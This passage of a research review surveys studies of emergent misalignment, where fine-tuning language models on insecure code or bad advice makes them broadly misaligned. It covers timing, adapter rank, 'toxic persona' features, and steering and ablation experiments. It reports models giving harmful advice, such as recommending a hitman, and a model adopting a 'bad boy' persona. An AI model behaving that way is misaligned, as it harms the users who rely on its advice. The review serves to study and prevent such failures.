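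With insecure code, the margin itself also rose early. Its average increase was 37.4 by step 20 and 39.5 by step 375, so about 95% of the rise came in the first 20 steps. Nadaf took no measurements between the start and step 20, so that early rise could have been smooth or abrupt.

Little of this movement is specific to harmful data. The first update on harmless chat favoured the misaligned answers more than the first update on insecure code did. The forecast for one dataset also predicted the movement caused by the other nearly as well. The correlation therefore mainly shows which questions have answers that are easy to shift. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the original model's activity predicts which prompts will produce harmful answers after training.

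Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, which tracked seven trait-related directions in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both harmless and dangerous training could cause large internal changes, but the two could still be told apart by the pattern across the seven directions.

Nadaf's results don't directly test the group's claim either, because they come from training on insecure code instead of bad advice and track the margin instead of the direction of a rank-1 adapter. The first update on insecure code also pointed five to seven times more strongly towards a higher margin than the weight changes in the group's three finished models did, so the early measurement can't describe the whole route to a misaligned model.

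### When harmful answers appear

A model's tendency toward misaligned answers can grow early in training even if its visible behavior changes only later, as Nadaf's figures illustrate. Before training, the average margin was about −79, a strong preference for the aligned answers. A rise of 39.5 covers only about half the distance to zero, so the model still preferred the aligned answers on average. It is therefore unsurprising that few of the answers Nadaf sampled were misaligned.

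Schreiber and Goldstein provide the clearest evidence of a late change in behaviour. They trained models on insecure code for 40 steps of 128 examples each, saved about eight checkpoints, and compared each with a checkpoint from a model trained on secure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open model with 671 billion weights, the difference in alignment stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. By step 8 the model had already learned 93% of the coding task.

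In the seven runs that became misaligned, the last checkpoint without a significant difference came anywhere from step 8 to step 36. In two runs of the same model, Qwen3-235B, it came at steps 12 and 24. These steps depend partly on how many answers were sampled, because a larger sample could reveal a small difference sooner. The sharp decline in DeepSeek-V3.1 is harder to attribute to a cutoff, because Schreiber and Goldstein averaged scores on a scale from 0 to 10. But the checkpoints were more than 500 training examples apart, too far to distinguish a jump from a fast, steady decline.

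Misalignment rose more gradually in experiments on the group's own kind of data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B and other models on several datasets, including the financial advice. In most cases, misalignment increased logarithmically as the training loss fell, with no obvious jump. This relates misalignment to how much a model has learned, not to time. In some runs the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, so misalignment could still have appeared within a short period.

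The delay affects whether stopping training early can prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven runs, they could stop before any significant misalignment appeared and keep at least 90% of the coding skill. With medical advice, stopping early avoided the loss of truthfulness in only 67% of cases.

A checkpoint may already have changed even if its answers are still acceptable. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters, which sometimes predicted that a training procedure would cause misalignment before any sampled answers showed it. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests with adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 held up about as well as the version trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned model.

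## Why would a model learn general misalignment instead of just the bad task?

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give such advice without changing its other behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to explain why this often doesn't happen. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the group argues that broad misalignment has a lower training loss than narrow misalignment. Nadaf describes broad misalignment as a solution that training reaches easily, and Li and colleagues describe it as easier to induce than misalignment on a single task.

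Having a lower loss and being easier for training to find are separate advantages. Training changes the weights in small steps that follow the local slope of the loss, so it can settle on a nearby solution and never reach one with lower loss further away. Later experiments suggest that general misalignment has these advantages for some combinations of model, data and training method, but not for all.

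### Insecure code and the size of the adapter

Insecure code is the clearest exception. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on it using adapters of four different ranks and full fine-tuning, which varied how much training could change the model.

| Training method | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
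| Rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | at most 1.6% |

Models with larger adapters replied in code more often, but this does not explain their lower misalignment rate, because the rate also fell when only coherent prose answers were counted. The fully fine-tuned model learned to write insecure code, but its misalignment rate was at most 0.75% at every checkpoint, so it found a narrow solution without first becoming broadly misaligned.

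Drake and Eberstadt propose that training takes a shortcut by using a persona already present in the model. A malicious character would write insecure code some of the time. A rank-1 adapter has too little capacity to learn a mechanism for that task alone, but it can make the character more prominent. This improves the model's predictions a little and also strengthens the character's other traits. With more capacity, the adapter can learn the task-specific mechanism without relying on the character.

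To test this, they pushed the model's activations towards the persona and measured the slope of the training loss. A negative slope means the persona improves predictions. Before fine-tuning, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code, −0.37 on secure code and about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, it was −0.004, so the persona had stopped helping. However, about 70% of the initial benefit also appears with code that has no security holes, which is a problem for the explanation.

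The rank results have other weaknesses. Drake and Eberstadt trained only one model per rank, and the same experiment at 7B and 14B gave rates of about 2% or less at every rank. Larger adapters were not clearly better at the task either. The rate of insecure code was 1.4% at rank 1, 3.2% at rank 8, 1.4% at rank 32 and 5.4% at rank 64. The gap between adapters and full fine-tuning is better supported because it recurred across four random seeds.

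One might also suppose that general misalignment is easier because it needs a smaller change to the weights. Drake and Eberstadt's results count against this for insecure code. They repeated full fine-tuning with a penalty added to the loss:

λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

θ stands for the current weights and θ₀ for the original ones, so a larger λ keeps the weights closer to their original values. The misalignment rate stayed between 0.12% and 1.12%, even when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning the coding task at all.

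### Why bad medical advice needs a different explanation

After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the same 32B model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time. Full fine-tuning has ample capacity, so a shortage of capacity can't be the cause there. Drake and Eberstadt therefore propose a second route. If the natural solution to the training task is already close to broad misalignment inside the model, learning the task produces broad misalignment whatever the capacity. On this view, the solution for bad medical advice is close to broad misalignment, and the solution for insecure code is far from it.

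Drake and Eberstadt had the training answers rated for how openly harmful they were, and found that more openly harmful data did not tend to cause more misalignment. The slope of the loss along the persona direction, measured after full fine-tuning, was a better guide to misalignment than these ratings.

| Training data | Rated openness of harm | Size of slope after training | Misalignment rate |
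|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |
| Financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |

The four datasets rank in the same order by slope as by misalignment rate. Two rankings of four items would match by chance one time in 24, so this is only suggestive. The pattern also failed at 7B, where the slope after medical training was 0.013 although about 24% of answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt tried to measure distance directly, but their measure barely separated medical advice from code.

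GPT-4o is a further difficulty because Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI made it misaligned by training it on insecure code, as they report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Drake and Eberstadt note that this was full fine-tuning. They suggest that code lies closer to misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but they cannot measure the distance because GPT-4o's weights are private. Some evidence suggests that code is the weaker trigger in GPT-4o too. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, mild misalignment appeared with 25% bad health advice but only with 75% bad code.

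### The persona account

Both routes assume that the model can already represent a misaligned character. Wang and colleagues suggest that it learns to do this in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text from many kinds of speaker. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the model's representations of malicious characters, because they make the bad answers more probable and so lower the loss. Since these characters behave badly on other subjects, the model does too.

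Nadaf describes this as an inference about who wrote the training data. Such an inference could need little evidence. Suppose a reader believes that 1 adviser in 1,000 is malicious, that malicious advisers give dangerous answers 90% of the time, and that honest ones do so 5% of the time. Each dangerous answer multiplies the odds of malice by 0.9/0.05 = 18. After three, the odds are 18³ to 999, or about 5.8 to 1, a probability of 85%.

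If the user had asked for dangerous examples to use in a class, honest advisers would supply them just as often as malicious ones, so each answer would leave the odds that the adviser is malicious unchanged. Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, but something like it would explain why training on insecure code written for teaching did not make GPT-4o misaligned.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each with its own direction. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature.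 Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers.

Wang and colleagues picked features for their effect on misalignment, so the success of the steering is unsurprising. It is more informative that the strongest features concern characters and tones of voice, several of them sarcastic, rather than medicine, cars or code.

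Experiments with reinforcement learning also support the group's claim that general misalignment is easy to learn. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a single score for each answer instead of a text to imitate. OpenAI's o3-mini still became broadly misaligned when the score rewarded bad advice, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona. One score per answer contains very little information about how to be harmful in general, so the model probably had much of that information before this training.

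#### Where the persona might come from

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models with about 8 to 27 billion parameters. They selected features whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery. About a fifth of these caused misalignment when used to steer the model, while features drawn at random from the same pool almost never did. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

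They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. Recurring themes included villains, domination and coercive control, and many of the documents were opinion posts or fan pages about fictional characters. The companies behind the four models have not published their pretraining data, so the million documents serve as a substitute for it. The search shows what kind of text activates the features, but not that such text created them.

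Fine-tuning on the human-written villain texts never raised the misalignment rate above 4.6%, even after Vetter and colleagues reformatted them as questions and answers, and many of the resulting answers were incoherent. New question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same texts raised the rate to 10.4% in Gemma 3, while pairs written from random documents gave 4.0%. The subject of the villain texts therefore matters, but so does either the question-and-answer format or something about machine-written prose.

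### Removing and adding the persona

Nadaf tests most directly whether general misalignment depends on a persona. Before any harmful training, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the same speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected only how the speaker was described. Nadaf derived a small set of persona directions from many such differences, and these directions overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects.

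Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations. The misalignment rate was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% without the removal and 27.5% when random directions were removed. When Nadaf instead added the persona directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, misalignment rose with the strength of the addition and reached 45.4%, while almost all the answers remained coherent.

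The removal also eliminated the trained behaviour, so it prevented the general solution without producing a narrow one. A score for how reliably the model gave bad advice on its training subject fell from 0.902 to zero. That score depends on the same alignment judgements as the misalignment rate, so it could hardly have stayed high while the misalignment rate fell. Nadaf can't tell whether the removal took out something specific to general misalignment or the ability to play any bad character.

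The persona also seems to matter more while misalignment is forming than afterwards. Removing the same directions from a finished model cut its misalignment by only 36%. Drake and Eberstadt also found a smaller effect when they added a persona direction from one 32B model to another that shared only its pretraining. The misalignment rate was 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

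Nadaf also found that the original model's loss curved upwards about seven times as steeply along a set of weight directions derived from the group's published models as along random directions. This ruled out one reason why general misalignment might be easy to reach, which is that the loss is nearly flat along the persona directions. Training could then move the model along them with almost no increase in that loss. The persona may still lower the loss on bad advice.

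#### When steering away from the persona backfires

Drake and Eberstadt found that steering a model away from a persona that might cause misalignment can make the model more misaligned when done during training. They fully fine-tuned a 7B model on bad medical advice, and steering away from the persona raised the misalignment rate from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training seeds. Steering along random directions gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%.

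They attribute this to training compensating for the subtraction. Suppose that predicting the medical answers well requires a persona strength of 3. If researchers subtract 4 during training, the weights must supply 7 to reach 3. Once the subtraction stops, the strength is 7. Nadaf's method avoids this because it deletes all activity along the persona directions, including any that the weights add to compensate.

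The result is therefore a reason to be wary of one way of preventing misalignment, and it supports the view that the persona helps the model fit medical advice. Compensation could also explain why steering towards the persona while training on insecure code produced no extra misalignment. With steering already supplying the persona, training would have put less pressure on the weights to strengthen it.

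### Fine-tuned models do not simply play a villain

Li and colleagues object to the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil character. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original versions, which they made harmful either by instructing them to be evil or by starting the conversation with eight evil example answers.

The fine-tuned models again gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to their training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.745 between distance and harm. The correlation was −0.082 for the models instructed to be evil and +0.429 for those shown evil examples. If all three methods brought out the same character in the same way, the correlations should have been similar.

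The models behind these averages differed widely. With the evil instruction, the correlation was +0.693 for Gemma 3 but −0.663 for OLMo, close to OLMo's −0.645 after fine-tuning. So a prompted persona can produce the pattern, at least in OLMo.

A persona account is also compatible with the difference in the other models. An instruction to be evil applies equally to every question, whereas fine-tuning may strengthen a persona mostly for prompts like those in the training data. Li and colleagues' results make a complete switch of character unlikely, but they don't rule out a persona whose influence varies from prompt to prompt.

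### Is it just the loss of safety training?

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) proposes that a model keeps harmful tendencies from pretraining, which later training suppresses, and that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes this suppression rather than creating new tendencies.

Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-trained model and a misaligned model trained on insecure code. The base and misaligned models gave similar probabilities to a harmful answer about killing dangerous humans, while the instruction-trained model gave it a much lower probability. Giordani also measured activity along the direction that separates the instruction-trained model from the base model. In the deeper layers, the misaligned model's activity had moved back towards the base model's.

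This comparison lacks a model trained on secure code, which would show whether the drift is specific to harmful training. Drake and Eberstadt included that control for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. Four fine-tuned versions of the instruction-trained model all drifted towards the base model to nearly the same extent, with cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.80 to the direction from the instruction-trained model to the base model. These included models trained on secure code and fully fine-tuned models that almost never gave misaligned answers. Only the adapter trained on insecure code also moved towards the persona.

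Models with less safety training to lose are an even better test. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. It started with a few narrow faults but no general misalignment, and after training on bad advice it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Drake and Eberstadt's base model, which had no instruction training to lose, also became misaligned after training on bad medical advice.

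Safety training may still offer some protection in other settings. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced more misalignment in the helpful-only version of o3-mini than in the safety-trained one. The erosion of safety training could therefore make misalignment worse in some cases, but it does not explain why harmful and harmless data have such different effects.

### Do the model's personas break down?

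In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) suggest that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. They asked models to play 100 characters and answer a moral questionnaire as each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 73% of GPT-4o's ratings were 0 or 5, compared with 19% before fine-tuning and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code.

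The characters also became less consistent. After training on insecure code, a measure of how steadily a character repeats its own answers fell by an average of 75% across four model families. In Qwen3-235B, the activations produced by 1,000 different characters varied along fewer independent directions, mainly in the last layers. In two Qwen models, consistency fell by 38% to 47% after training on the group's three datasets, compared with 26% after training on good medical advice.

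Much of the instability comes from fine-tuning of any kind, since training on secure code reduced consistency by 60%. The extreme ratings are more specific to harmful data. General incompetence doesn't explain them, because none of the four families showed a detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o still followed simple instructions perfectly.

One of Costa and Vicente's findings counts against the idea that the models simply adopt a toxic persona. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when asked to play toxic characters, while the models trained on insecure code rated both highly when they answered without a role. But models can endorse good values on a questionnaire and still give harmful advice, so this is weak evidence about what drives their behaviour elsewhere.

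Costa and Vicente say that collapse can happen alongside a shift towards darker characters. Collapse is unlikely to explain the misalignment without that shift. A model that could no longer keep its characters apart should become erratic, but that alone doesn't explain why it would recommend a hitman.
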